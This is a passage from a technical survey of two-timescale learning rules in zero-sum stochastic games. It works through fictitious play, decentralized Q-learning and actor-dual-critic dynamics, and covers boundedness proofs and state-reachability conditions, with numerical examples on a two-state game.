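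In this kind of timescale separation, both players adjust their policies at the same speed and only the guesses about the future change slowly, unlike the kind in which one player learns more slowly than the other. Leslie and colleagues also find it plausible as a description of behaviour. A guess about what a state is worth acts like a preference, and models in evolutionary game theory often assume that preferences change more slowly than actions.

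The slowness has a price, which one can calculate for the two-state game. Suppose that both players already mix evenly and that the guesses are zero at time 1. The solution is then

u(A) = ½ (1 − 1/√t)² and u(B) = u(A) + 1 − 1/t.

The guess for A is 0.405 at time 100 and 0.490 at time 10,000, against a correct value of 0.5, so removing about nine-tenths of the error takes a hundred times as long. The error shrinks this slowly because guesses that are too low in every state make every stage game look worse, which feeds a fraction γ of the error back into the guesses. An error common to all states therefore shrinks like t^(−(1−γ)). With a discount factor of 0.9, reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as long. Leslie and colleagues state a rate of 1/t for every discount factor, but their own equations give the slower rate in this example. However, an error common to all states does little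 harm to the players' choices because it adds the same amount to the value of every action, so policies can be good long before the values are accurate.

In this model, both players adjust their policies in every state at every moment, and each sees the other's policy. Leslie and colleagues also describe a process closer to actual play, in which the game moves from state to state and each player sees only the opponent's actions. Each player updates its belief about the opponent only for the current state. In both processes, the players share one set of guesses, so player 2 expects to lose whatever player 1 expects to win from a state.

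### Fictitious play with separate estimates

Independent learners have no way to share their guesses. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, therefore let each player keep its own. For every state, a player stores a belief about the opponent's policy there and a table Q̂(s, a, b) with an entry for each pair of actions. When the game is in state s, the player does the following:

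1. It plays the action with the highest expected payoff in its own table, given its belief.
2. It sees the opponent's action and moves its belief towards that action with a step α.
3. It moves its table for s, with a smaller step β, towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state.

The player estimates the value of a state s as the most it could expect there given its belief about the opponent's action, which is the maximum over a of Σ Q̂(s, a, b) × (believed probability of b), summing over b. If the player knows the payoffs and transition probabilities, it can update the whole table for s at once. Otherwise, it updates only the entry for the actions just played, using the reward and next state it observed, and plays a random action with a small probability so that it keeps sampling every entry.

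Both step sizes shrink with the number of visits to the state, and the ratio β/α tends to zero. Ozdaglar and colleagues explain that the players count visits rather than rounds because a player who has rarely been in a state has had little chance to refine its belief about play there. It should therefore still give a new observation a lot of weight, even late in the game.

They also compare the rule with Shapley's value iteration. Fictitious play updates one state at a time instead of all at once, and moves each estimate only part of the way to its target. It also uses a maximum against a belief where Shapley uses the value of a matrix game. If the belief is wrong, the maximum differs from the value, and updates based on it are not guaranteed to bring different estimates closer together. Updating the estimates slowly gives the beliefs time to approach an equilibrium of the stage game, where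 the maximum and the value agree. An earlier rule called Hyper-Q made similar updates on a single timescale, and has no convergence guarantee in any class of Markov games.

With separate estimates, unlike shared guesses, the players' stage games can stop being zero-sum. Suppose that in state A, player 1 gets +1 if the actions match and −1 if they don't, while player 2 gets the opposite. If each player believes that the other plays action 1 three times in four, player 1 expects 0.5 from playing action 1, and player 2 expects 0.5 from playing action 2. Both players now think that A is worth 0.5 to them, although one can win only what the other loses. These estimates enter the payoff tables for every state that can lead to A, so the two players' payoffs in those tables no longer sum to zero. Fictitious play doesn't always converge in such games.

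A simple way to avoid the mismatch is for each player to also keep a belief about its own policy and value a state by its expected payoff when both players act on those beliefs. Tables that summed to zero at the start would then keep doing so. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar mention this option only to show how much easier the analysis would become, since they consider it unnatural behavior for a player. They keep the maximum and prove that the mismatch disappears over time.

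### Decentralized Q-learning, line by line

A payoff-based player can't use fictitious play, because it never sees the opponent's actions, which it would need to update its belief and its table for the stage game. In their decentralized Q-learning, Sayin and colleagues replace both with the local q-function, which changes when the opponent's policy does. The stage game still needs to change slowly. Since the player has no table to update slowly, it slowly updates the value estimates that determine the stage game.

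For each state, a player stores an estimate q̂(s, a) for each of its own actions, a value estimate v̂(s) and a count of its visits. In every round it goes through five lines:

1. It observes the current state s′.
2. It updates the estimate for the state s it has just left and the action a it took there: q̂(s, a) ← q̂(s, a) + ᾱ [ r + γ v̂(s′) − q̂(s, a) ], where r is the reward it received in s. The step ᾱ is α/π(a | s), the fast step divided by the probability of the action, or 1 if that ratio is greater than 1.
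3. It adds one to the visit count of s′.
4. It computes the softmax policy π for the estimates q̂(s′, ·) and draws an action from it.
5. It collects the reward and updates the value estimate with the slow step: v̂(s′) ← v̂(s′) + β [ Σ π(a | s′) q̂(s′, a) − v̂(s′) ], summing over its own actions.

The estimate for an action changes one round late because line 2 uses the state that the action led to. The division by π(a | s) comes from Leslie and Collins' individual Q-learning, and the upper limit of 1 keeps the estimates bounded.

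In line 2, decentralized Q-learning values the next state using v̂(s′), a separate number that changes slowly. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest current estimate at that state instead, so a change in the estimates there can immediately affect every state that leads to it. Line 5 then moves v̂(s′) towards what the player currently expects from its own policy. It uses the action estimates from before the latest reward, because line 2 doesn't use that reward until the next round.

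This example follows two consecutive visits to state A in the two-state game. All estimates start at zero, the temperature is 1, and the step sizes are fixed at α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 for simplicity. On the first visit, both players mix evenly and happen to play action 1. The value estimates stay at zero because all the action estimates are zero. Player 1 receives a reward of +1 for the match, and the game stays in A, which happens with probability 3/4 after a match.

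Each player now updates its estimate for the action it played, with a step size of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Player 1's target is 1 + ½ × 0 = 1, so its estimate for action 1 rises from 0 to 0.4. Player 2's estimate for action 1 falls to −0.4. On the second visit, player 1's softmax policy gives action 1 a probability of 0.599, so its expected payoff is 0.599 × 0.4 = 0.239. Its value estimate for A moves a tenth of the way from 0 to 0.239, which brings it to 0.024.

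Suppose player 1 plays action 1 again, while player 2 switches to action 2. The mismatch gives player 1 a reward of −1, and the game moves to B, where the value estimate is still zero. Player 1's step is now 0.2/0.599 = 0.334, so its estimate for action 1 falls from 0.4 to −0.068.

| In state A | Player 1's action estimates | Player 1's chance of action 1 | Player 1's value estimate | Player 2's action estimates | Player 2's chance of action 1 | Player 2's value estimate |
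|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Second visit | 0.4, 0 | 0.599 | 0.024 | −0.4, 0 | 0.401 | −0.016 |
| After the second visit | −0.068, 0 | 0.483 | 0.024 | −0.4, 0.334 | 0.324 | −0.016 |

Player 1's estimate for action 1 has changed direction after a single bad result, while its estimate of A's value has moved by less than 0.03 in total. If the game returns to A after a match in B, player 1 will count that match as 2 + ½ × 0.024 = 2.012. With the correct value of A, player 1 would count the match as 2.25.

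The players' value estimates for A are also already mismatched. They sum to 0.008 instead of zero, although both players started from zero and saw the same rewards with opposite signs. Each player weights its estimates by its own policy, which gives more probability to actions with higher estimates, so both values are slightly too high.

### Choosing the steps and the temperature

In the actual rule, α, β and the temperature depend on how often the player has visited the state. After c visits, the steps can be α = c^(−ρ) and β = c^(−σ), with 1/2 < ρ < σ ≤ 1. The temperature can fall to a small positive floor, which leaves the value estimates near the equilibrium values. It can also fall to zero, about as slowly as 1/log c, and the estimates then converge to the equilibrium values if the game meets a stronger condition on how its states connect.

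In decentralized Q-learning, the players use their bound on the rewards to choose initial estimates in a sensible range and to set the temperature. A player who starts every estimate at zero doesn't need the bound to choose them, but still needs it to use Sayin and colleagues' schedule for cooling the temperature to zero, because that schedule depends on how far apart two estimates can be.

Counting visits separately for each state complicates the timescale separation. Suppose that ρ = 0.9 and σ = 1, and that the players have visited state A a million times and state B a thousand times. The slow step in B is 0.001, while the fast step in A is only about 0.000004. One visit can therefore change the slow value estimate of B much more than the fast estimates in A. For this reason, Sayin and colleagues require more than β/α tending to zero. Their condition compares slow steps with fast steps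 taken after more visits, which lets the rule tolerate such differences in visit counts as long as the players visit all states at comparable frequencies. Steps of the form above satisfy this condition.

The players don't have to decide who learns faster, because each has a fast and a slow step. But the convergence theorem assumes that both use the same two sequences of steps. This assumption requires less coordination than assigning the players different roles, and two players who adopt the same standard rule satisfy it automatically. The theorem as stated doesn't cover two players who each pick their own exponents.

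### Actor-dual-critic dynamics

Decentralized Q-learning computes a new policy from its estimates in every round. Many other reinforcement learning methods, called actor-critic methods, store a policy (the actor) and adjust it gradually using estimates (the critic).

*Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games* (Leslie and Collins, 2003) had already used two timescales in matrix games, where a learner has no future values to estimate. For games with several states, Sayin and colleagues mention a 2018 actor-critic rule by Pérolat, Piot and Pietquin, which estimates values quickly and changes the policy slowly. The rule works in multistage games, where play never returns to a state, but Pérolat and colleagues left general zero-sum Markov games as an open problem. When play can return to a state, a critic faster than the policy would help the learner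 keep up with the opponent, but a slower one would keep the stage game nearly fixed.

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, give each player both. Their model is the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The fast critic is the set of action estimates q̂(s, a), and the slow critic is the set of value estimates v̂(s). The estimates start at zero and the policy starts out uniform. In each round a player does the following:

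1. It observes the current state s′.
2. The fast critic updates the estimate for the previous state s and action a: q̂(s, a) ← q̂(s, a) + (λ/π(a | s)) [ r + γ v̂(s′) − q̂(s, a) ].
3. The actor moves the policy at every state: π(· | s) ← π(· | s) + α [ g(s) − π(· | s) ], where g(s) is the epsilon-greedy response to the estimates q̂(s, ·).
4. The slow critic moves the value estimate of every state: v̂(s) ← v̂(s) + β [ Σ π(a | s) q̂(s, a) − v̂(s) ].
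5. The player draws an action from its new policy at s′ and collects the reward.

Lines 2 to 4 all start from the previous round's numbers, so their order doesn't matter. An epsilon-greedy response divides a small probability ε evenly among all the actions and gives the rest to the action with the highest estimate. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the favoured action gets 0.95 and the other 0.05.

Suppose that player 1's estimates in A are 0.4 and 0 and that its policy there is still even. With λ = 0.2, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the actor raises the probability of action 1 from 0.5 to 0.545, a tenth of the way to 0.95. The small step α keeps the policy from changing abruptly. The slow critic moves the value estimate a twentieth of the way towards 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, from 0 to 0.01. Softmax at temperature 1 would have set the probability of action 1 to 0.599 immediately. The actor responds only to which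 estimate is highest, so it would still have moved to 0.545 if the estimate for action 1 had been only 0.01, whereas softmax would have given that action a probability of 0.5025.

Donmez and colleagues set the three steps by the total number of rounds k:

λ = (k + 1)^(−ρ), α = (k + 1)^(−σ), β = 1/(k + 1), with 1/2 < ρ < σ < 1.

Eventually, the action estimates change fastest, the policies more slowly, and the value estimates slowest. The opponent's policy and the stage game are almost fixed while the action estimates adjust, so the estimates can approach the correct local q-function. As the policies adjust, the action estimates are accurate and the stage game is still almost fixed, so the two actors behave much like players in fictitious play and approach an equilibrium of the stage game. The policies are near that equilibrium by the time the value estimates have changed appreciably, so the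 value estimates approximately follow Shapley's iteration. Decentralized Q-learning needs only two speeds because its policy is a direct function of the action estimates.

The actor also changes what the players play. Each update moves the stored policy a small step towards the latest response, so the stored policy is a weighted average of past responses. Players using the actor-dual-critic rule play this average, so the guarantee applies to the policies in use, whereas Sayin and colleagues' theorem for decentralized Q-learning is about an average that nobody plays. The policies in use end up near an equilibrium if the game can move from any state to any other in a single round.

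The two rules compare as follows.

| | Decentralized Q-learning | Actor-dual-critic dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for each state | An estimate for each own action, a value estimate and a visit count | An estimate for each own action, a value estimate and a policy |
| Played | The softmax policy for the current estimates | The stored policy, an average of epsilon-greedy responses |
| Changed in each round | One action estimate and the current state's value | One action estimate, and the policy and value at every state |
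| Steps | Two, set by visits to the state | Three, set by the total number of rounds |
| Exploration | A positive temperature, with a floor or falling slowly to zero | A fixed ε, which gives each of n actions a probability of at least ε/n |
| Known beforehand | Own actions, the states, the discount factor and a bound on rewards | Own actions, the states and the discount factor |

Both rules use little memory. If each player has ten actions, decentralized Q-learning stores 12 numbers per state and the actor-dual-critic rule stores 21, while fictitious play stores 110 for the table and the belief alone.

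Setting the steps by the total number of rounds is simpler than counting visits, but it handles states that come up late less well. With ρ = 0.6, a player who first reaches a state in round one million takes a fast step of only about 0.00025 before the division, while a visit count would give a full-sized step. By then, the actor has been adjusting the policy for that state since the first round, using estimates that contain no information.

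Both rules differ from the scheme of Chen and colleagues, who keep the value estimates fixed during an inner loop of many rounds and update them only when the loop ends.

### How far apart are the speeds in practice?

The two speeds separate fully only in the limit, and the gap between them can grow very slowly. In their simulations, Sayin and colleagues use exponents of 0.9 and 1, so after a million visits to a state the slow step is still a quarter the size of the fast one. Exponents of 0.55 and 1 would separate them by a factor of ten after about 170 visits, but the larger fast steps would leave more noise in the action estimates.

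The simulations by Donmez and colleagues are more extreme. They ran both rules for ten million rounds on randomly generated zero-sum games with three states, three actions per player and a discount factor of 0.8. For the actor-dual-critic rule, they set the actor's step to (k + 1)^(−0.95) and the slow critic's to 10/(k + 1), capped at 1. The factor of 10 makes no difference in the limit, but it left the slow critic's step about 4.5 times larger than the actor's at the end of the run. The slow critic's step would become the smaller of the two, as intended, only after about 10²⁰ rounds. They had good reason to speed up the value updates, because with a step of 1/(k + 1) and this discount factor, an error common to all states would shrink only like k^(−0.2).

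The Nash gap nevertheless fell below the theoretical bound for ε = 0.002, a bound of at most 0.1 in these games. Decentralized Q-learning did about as well, although Donmez and colleagues had to measure its gap on the players' average play because it has no actor. The experiment is encouraging for the actor-dual-critic rule, but it doesn't test the proof's explanation of why the rule works, because the players never updated their values more slowly than their policies.

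## What keeps the estimates bounded?

A convergence proof for rules like these compares the learner's estimates with the solution of a differential equation, and the comparison works only while the estimates stay within a fixed range. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024) explain in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* that one must first show that the estimates are bounded with probability 1, which is hard in general, and that convergence then follows easily. Boundedness is hard to show because the noise in a sample and the size of a single update usually both grow with the estimates.

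The estimates can grow without bound even when the differential equation converges. For example, the equation dx/dt = −x³ takes every starting point to zero. The matching update is x ← x − αx³, and step sizes α = 1, 1/2, 1/3, … satisfy all the usual conditions. But starting from x = 3, even without noise, x goes to −24, then to 6,888, then to about −10¹¹. Each update overshoots zero by more than the one before, and the step sizes don't shrink fast enough to stop this.

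In Q-learning with a softmax policy, estimates overshoot because the step is divided by the probability of the action. With a step of 0.2 and a probability of 0.05, the normalised step is 0.2/0.05 = 4, so the estimate moves four times the distance to its target. An estimate of 0 with a target of 1 jumps to 4, and its error grows from 1 to 3. In general, a normalised step of s multiplies the distance to the target by |1 − s|, so the distance grows whenever s is above 2.

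The softmax formula can make the next jump even larger. Suppose the temperature is 1, the estimates for two actions are 0 and 3, and the first action always pays −1. Its probability is 0.047, so when the player tries it, the estimate drops from 0 to about −4.2. With an estimate that low, the player waits about 1,360 visits on average before trying the action again. If the step is still 0.2 by then, the estimate jumps to about 870. That number would enter the state's value estimate and, through it, the targets in every state that leads there.

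### Capping the step

Leslie and Collins only assume that the estimates stay bounded. Sayin and colleagues prove it for decentralized Q-learning, using the algorithm's cap of 1 on the normalised step. They show in Proposition 1 that if all the estimates start between −D and D, they stay in that range, where D = R/(1 − γ) and R is the bound on the size of the rewards.

The proof is short. Suppose that all the estimates are in the interval at some round. The target for an action estimate is r + γ v̂(s′), whose size is at most R + γD. Since R = (1 − γ)D, this is exactly D. With a step ᾱ between 0 and 1, the new estimate is

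(1 − ᾱ) × (old estimate) + ᾱ × (target),

which lies between two points of the interval. A value estimate moves part of the way towards Σ π(a | s) q̂(s, a), and this is an average of numbers in the interval. So every estimate is still in the interval after the round, and the same argument applies to the next one.

In the two-state game, R is 2 and γ is 1/2, so D is 4 and the largest possible target is 2 + ½ × 4 = 4. A smaller interval would not work. For example, estimates between −3 and 3 can produce a target of 3.5, which is outside that range. The interval from −D to D always contains the true values, because no pair of policies can give a player a value larger than D in magnitude.

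The proof doesn't use the temperature or anything about the opponent, so the bound holds on every run, even if the opponent changes policy arbitrarily. The learner also doesn't need to know R for the estimates to stay bounded. If the largest starting estimate is B > D, the same argument works with B in place of D, because R + γB is then at most B.

When the cap holds the normalised step at 1, the latest sample replaces the estimate, and the player loses everything it had learned about that action. The cap also prevents the equal rates that the division was meant to produce. At a step of 0.2 and a probability of 0.05, the estimate moves on average 5% of the way to its target per visit, instead of the 20% it would move without the cap. The convergence proof relies on equal rates, so the cap must eventually stop taking effect.

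Proposition 2 shows that it does. Two estimates between −D and D differ by at most 2D, so softmax gives each of the |A| actions a probability of at least 1/(|A| exp(2D/τ)). The normalised step is then at most

|A| α exp(2D/τ).

If the temperature τ has a positive floor, the exponential is bounded while α tends to zero, so the product eventually stays below 1. The proof uses the cap to bound the estimates, then uses that bound to show that the probabilities stay away from zero. Without the cap in the early rounds, the probabilities could keep shrinking and the steps could keep growing.

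The guarantee can take many visits to begin. In the two-state game with temperature 1 and a step of c^(−0.9) after c visits, the product is 2e⁸c^(−0.9), which falls below 1 only after about 15,700 visits to a state. If the discount factor were 0.9 instead of 1/2, D would be 20 and this would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ visits. The proposition also covers a temperature that falls to zero, if it falls slowly enough that α shrinks faster than exp(2D/τ) grows. With one of Sayin and colleagues' cooling schedules, starting from temperature 1 in the two-state game, the guarantee begins after about 2.8 million visits, when the temperature has fallen only to 0.63.

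These figures are very pessimistic. When the value estimates are correct, the targets in either state of the example span a range of only 2.5. For estimates within that range at temperature 1, the cap stops binding after 18 visits. The cap also binds only when the player draws an action whose probability is below α. With two actions, the chance of this is less than α once α is below 1/2, so at any temperature the cap binds on average at most about 30 times in the first million visits to a state.

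### A floor under the probabilities

The actor-dual-critic rule of Donmez and colleagues divides the step in the same way but has no cap. Its policy starts out uniform and only moves towards epsilon-greedy responses, so no action's probability falls below ε/|A|, whatever the estimates are.

With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the floor is 0.05. If the fast step is (k + 1)^(−0.6), the normalised step is at most 20(k + 1)^(−0.6), which falls below 1 after about 150 stages (rounds of play). From then on, every update is an average of the old estimate and the target, as in Proposition 1. Only finitely many updates happen before then, and each can enlarge the estimates only by a finite factor, so the estimates are bounded, but not necessarily by D.

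Early overshoots can be large because the step sizes start at 1. Suppose the two-state game begins in A and moves to B at the next stage. The actor's first step has size 1, so the policy in B is already an epsilon-greedy response to all-zero estimates, say 0.95 for action 1 and 0.05 for action 2. If player 1 draws action 2 and the actions match, the reward is 2 and the normalised step is 2^(−0.6)/0.05 = 13.2. The estimate for action 2 goes from 0 to 26.4, although no policy can earn more than 4.

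A normalised step s above 1 can multiply the largest estimate by up to 2s − 1. In the worst case, these factors multiply over all the early stages, which gives a bound with more than fifty digits. The estimates could come near this bound only if the player drew an unlikely action at almost every stage, so it is a poor guide to typical play. But even a moderate overshoot can last a long time if it reaches the value estimates, where errors common to all states fade slowly. In Donmez and colleagues' simulations, with ε = 0.002 and three actions, normalised steps above 1 remain possible for the first 197,000 of the ten million rounds.

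Adding a cap to this rule would be an easy improvement. The proof of Proposition 1 would then bound the estimates by D from the start, and with ε = 0.1 and two actions, the cap would stop binding after the same 150 stages.

### Projection

A more general remedy is to choose a bounded set in advance and, whenever an update takes the estimate outside it, move the estimate back to the nearest point in the set. Sayin and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Guo and co-authors that projects its iterates onto a ball of fixed radius. A 2026 log-barrier method clips its value updates.

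Projection guarantees that the estimates stay bounded, but it can change where they settle. If Shapley's iteration for the two-state game clipped its values to between −1 and 1, it would settle at 1/3 for A and 1 for B instead of 0.5 and 1.5. Clipping B lowers the value of A too, even though 0.5 is within the allowed range. Even when the set contains the right answer, projection adds a term to the differential equation to represent the push back into the set at its boundary. According to Liu and colleagues, analysing that term usually takes detailed knowledge of the particular problem.

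Decentralized Q-learning could easily replace the cap with projection onto the interval from −D to D. The estimates would still be bounded, so the argument for Proposition 2 would still apply. Once the normalised steps fell below 1, the updates would stay in the interval without projection. Until then, projection would allow larger errors than the cap does. In the example with a normalised step of 4, projection would leave the estimate at 4, the edge of the interval, while the cap would put it at the target of 1.

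### The Borkar–Meyn criterion

Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to prove boundedness without a cap or a projection. Take an update of the form

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ [ h(xₖ) + noise ],

where the function h, often called the field, gives the average direction of movement. The criterion looks at the field very far from the origin, through the limit of h(cx)/c as c grows, written h∞(x). Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar (2015), in *A Generalization of the Borkar-Meyn Theorem for Stochastic Recursive Inclusions*, list the original conditions, which are in essence:

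1. The field h is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x, and the limit h∞ exists.
2. Every solution of dx/dt = h∞(x) goes to the origin, and solutions that start near the origin stay near it.
3. The step sizes satisfy the usual conditions.
4. The noise has mean zero, and its mean square is at most a constant times 1 + |x|².

The estimates are then bounded with probability 1.

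The proof splits time into long windows. If the estimates are very large at the start of a window, the proof divides all the estimates in that window by their starting size, so the rescaled path starts at distance 1 from the origin. The rescaled path nearly follows dx/dt = h∞(x), which brings it well inside distance 1 by the end of the window. The actual estimates have therefore shrunk by a fixed factor. This continues until they are back in some fixed ball. They can't escape to infinity from there, because they can move only a limited distance in one window.

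The field of individual Q-learning passes this test if the values of future states are held fixed. The field for an action's estimate is then the action's average payoff against the opponent's policy, minus the estimate. The payoff is bounded, so the payoff divided by c goes to zero as c grows, and the rescaled field tends to −q. In matching pennies, for instance, the field for the difference u between player 1's two estimates was 2 tanh(w/2τ) − u, where w is the same difference for player 2. The rescaled field is 2 tanh(cw/2τ)/c − u, which tends to −u. All solutions of dq/dt = −q shrink to zero exponentially, as the test requires.

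However, the noise condition fails for an uncapped softmax player. Suppose the temperature is 1 and an action's estimate is −10, while its target and the other estimate are both 0. The action's probability is about 1 in 22,000, so the noise has a mean square of about 100 × 22,000 = 2.2 million. This grows exponentially as the estimate falls, so it eventually exceeds any constant multiple of 1 + |x|². A floor under the probabilities prevents this. If no probability is below 0.05, dividing by the probability multiplies the mean square by at most 20. Mixing a little uniform play into a softmax policy provides such a floor, so the criterion covers the mixed policy when the values are frozen.

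A further difficulty in games with several states is that successive samples are not independent, because each state depends on the one before. Liu and colleagues extend the criterion to noise that comes from a Markov chain. They mainly require that long-run averages along the chain settle down fast enough, and the field has to behave well only on average, not for every value of the noise. But they assume that the chain's transition probabilities don't depend on the estimates. This holds for a player who evaluates a fixed policy against a fixed opponent, but it fails when softmax players change their policies after every update, because their policies affect which states come next.

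### When the values move too

If the value estimates also move, the criterion must cover the case where they grow together with the action estimates. Multiplying all the estimates by c has the same effect on a softmax policy as dividing the temperature by c, so as c goes to infinity the policy becomes a hard maximum, which jumps from one action to another at a tie.

In the two-state game, player 1's rescaled value estimates could be 0 in A and 1 in B. If player 1 then plays action 1 in A, the discounted value of the next state averages ½ × ¼ = 1/8 when player 2 plays action 1 and ½ × ¾ = 3/8 when player 2 plays action 2. A tiny change in player 2's estimates near a tie therefore changes player 1's limiting field for action 1 in A by 1/4. The original criterion rules out such jumps because it requires h to be Lipschitz, which makes h∞ Lipschitz too. Here h isn't Lipschitz, because the effect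 of a small change in the opponent's policy grows in proportion to the value estimates.

Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar replace the field with a set-valued one, which gives a set of possible directions at each point and removes the need for a Lipschitz field. Neither of the paper's two versions applies directly, although the approach seems suited to jumps, because their definitions take the limit separately at each point. At an exact tie, softmax gives each of two actions probability 1/2 for every c, so the limiting set contains only the even mixture, which contributes 1/4 in the example. Suppose instead that the rescaled estimates approach the tie as c grows, with a gap of (τ log 3)/c in favour of action 1. Player 2's probability of action 1 then stays at 3/4, and the contribution stays at 3/16. The theorems require the limiting set at the tie to contain the limit of every such sequence, and it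 does not contain this one.

This problem goes away if the field at each point contains the directions for every possible pair of policies, not only the softmax ones. The set then always contains the true direction, and near-ties are no longer a problem because it already includes all mixtures. As before, rewards vanish from the limit. Let q be the size of the largest action estimate and v that of the largest value estimate. In the limit, q grows at a rate of at most γv − q and v at a rate of at most q − v, whatever the policies are. The larger of q and √γ × v therefore decays exponentially at a rate of at least 1 − √γ, which is 0.29 in the two-state game. All solutions go to zero, so the set-valued criterion holds for the enlarged field.

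This is still not a proof for the learning rules themselves. Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar's theorem uses one sequence of steps for all the estimates, while these rules use two or three, and the noise condition still requires the probabilities to stay above a fixed lower bound. The rules also update only some of the estimates in each round. *The O.D.E. Method* included a result for such asynchronous updates, but *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it asserted their stability without an explicit proof. *A Note on Stability in Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation without Communication Delays* (2023) proves stability under more general noise conditions. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025) applies the theory to updates whose step sizes depend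 on how often each estimate has changed, much as step sizes in decentralized Q-learning depend on visit counts.

These three papers study a single learner that maximises its average reward per unit of time, without a discount factor. The bound R/(1 − γ) goes to infinity as γ approaches 1, so the simple fixed-interval proof doesn't work in that setting. The updates also generally aren't contractions, which is one reason the 2024 paper relies on the Borkar–Meyn criterion. With a discount factor and a capped step, Proposition 1 makes the criterion unnecessary.

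## How often must every state be visited?

Bounded estimates can still be badly wrong if the players stop getting samples. Suppose state B in the two-state game were absorbing, so that play never left it. Whatever the players did, they would spend at most four rounds in A on average and then never return. Their estimates for A would rest on those few rewards, and no choice of step size or temperature could help.

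Ouhamma and Kamgarpour point out in *Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) that two common settings avoid this problem. An episodic game restarts after a fixed number of rounds, and a learner with a simulator can request a sample from any state. Players who learn from a single unbroken run of play can do neither, so convergence theorems for that setting make assumptions about how the states connect.

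### Some route or every route

The weakest condition in use is that for any two states s and s′, some sequence of action pairs takes the game from s to s′ with positive probability. Sayin and colleagues assume this for decentralized Q-learning when the temperature stays above a positive constant. The players don't need to know this sequence, because softmax players keep trying every action.

The two-state game meets this condition, and so does a variant in which only player 1's action determines whether the game stays in A (action 1) or moves to B (action 2). The rewards and the transitions from B are unchanged. The equilibrium values are still 0.5 and 1.5, and player 1 still mixes evenly, but player 2 now plays action 1 in A with probability 5/8 to offset B's higher value. Because player 1 mixes evenly, the game takes two rounds on average to move from A to B at equilibrium. During learning,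 however, the game may stay in A for a long time if player 1's estimates favour action 1.

When the temperature goes to zero, Sayin and colleagues require that the game can reach s′ from s with positive probability within some fixed number of rounds n, whatever actions the players take. The two-state game meets this condition with n = 1, because every action pair gives at least a 1/4 chance of moving to the other state. The variant does not meet it, because player 1 can play action 1 forever.

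"Whatever actions" has to include actions chosen in response to the states reached along the way. Suppose a single player moves between states 0, 1 and 2. Action a leads from 1 to 0, and action b leads from 2 to 0. Every other choice leads to 1 or 2 with equal chance. A player who starts in 1 or 2 and fixes any two actions in advance reaches 0 with positive probability, but a player who always chooses b in state 1 and a in state 2 never reaches 0.

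### Why the visits never stop

Sayin and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that the players visit every state infinitely often with probability 1, under either condition with its matching temperature schedule. For any state s′, they divide play into blocks of n rounds and find a number p > 0 such that each block contains a visit to s′ with probability at least p, whatever happened before. The probability of missing s′ in N consecutive blocks is then at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows. The same argument applies after each visit, so the players return to s′ infinitely often with probability 1.

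If every sequence of actions can lead to the state, p depends only on the game's transition probabilities, but if only some sequences can, p also depends on the players' randomness. Bounded estimates and a temperature floor keep every action's probability above some m > 0, so the players reach the state through a given sequence of n action pairs with probability at least m²ⁿ times the probability that those actions lead there.

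This probability can be very small. In the variant, two of player 1's estimates can differ by up to 8, so the lower bound on its chance of leaving A is 1/(1 + e⁸), or about 1 in 2,982, at temperature 1 and about 1 in 8.9 million at temperature 0.5.

Visiting every state infinitely often is not quite enough, which helps to explain the stronger condition for a falling temperature. In the variant, visits to B would continue even as the temperature went to zero. Once the cap on the normalised step α/π stops binding, every action has probability π of at least α. The steps α have an infinite sum, so player 1 leaves A infinitely often. But with α = c^(−0.9) after c visits, this guarantees an average of only about 30 visits to B during the first million visits to A. With such unequal visit counts, B's value estimate would no longer be effectively constant relative to the updates at A.

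The guarantee is even weaker if both players must choose action 2 to leave A. The lower bound on the probability of leaving is then α², which has a finite sum under the usual step-size conditions, so the players might visit B only finitely often. When every route works, p does not depend on the temperature, and neither problem can occur.

### The uniform hitting time

Bounding the number of samples requires knowing how long it takes to move between states. The uniform hitting time L bounds the expected time to reach any state from any other, whatever fixed policies the players use. In the two-state game, getting from A to B takes longest when the players match in every round. They then leave A with probability 1/4 per round, which takes four rounds on average. Getting from B to A takes two, so L = 4. In the variant, no finite L exists.

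Zhang assumes that L is finite, an assumption Ouhamma and Kamgarpour call strong reachability. Zhang lists two earlier methods that also assume this, one by Wei and colleagues in 2021 and one by Cai and colleagues in 2023. Wei and colleagues' method also requires players to know a bound on L beforehand.

In a finite game, L is finite exactly when no fixed deterministic policy pair avoids s′ forever. If the two players cooperate to delay arrival at s′ for as long as possible, they face a Markov decision process, in which some fixed deterministic policy pair achieves the longest expected delay. There are finitely many such pairs, so if none avoids s′ forever, the longest expected delay is finite. Conversely, if L is finite, the game reaches s′ within 2L rounds with probability at least 1/2. L also covers learners who keep changing their policies, since changing policies cannot cause a longer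 expected delay than the best fixed pair.

A finite L also keeps the visit counts comparable. The average gap between visits to a state is at most L + 1, so in the long run each state is visited in at least a fraction 1/(L + 1) of the rounds. For the two-state game this bound is 1/5, while B's actual share of the rounds under any fixed policies is between 1/3 and 3/5.

L can still be very large. In a row of 20 rooms where every action leads either to the next room or back to the first with equal chance, getting from the first room to the last takes about 1.05 million rounds on average.

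*A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) uses an intermediate condition called finite diameter. Whatever fixed policy the opponent uses, the learner must have a policy that reaches any state from any other in at most D rounds on average. In the two-state game, D is 2 because player 1 can always mismatch at least half the time. In the variant, player 1 meets the condition but player 2 doesn't, because player 1 can refuse to leave A. The condition suits a learner that plans its exploration, but a learner that only follows its payoff estimates may never choose the policy that reaches an unvisited state.

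### Mixing and aperiodicity

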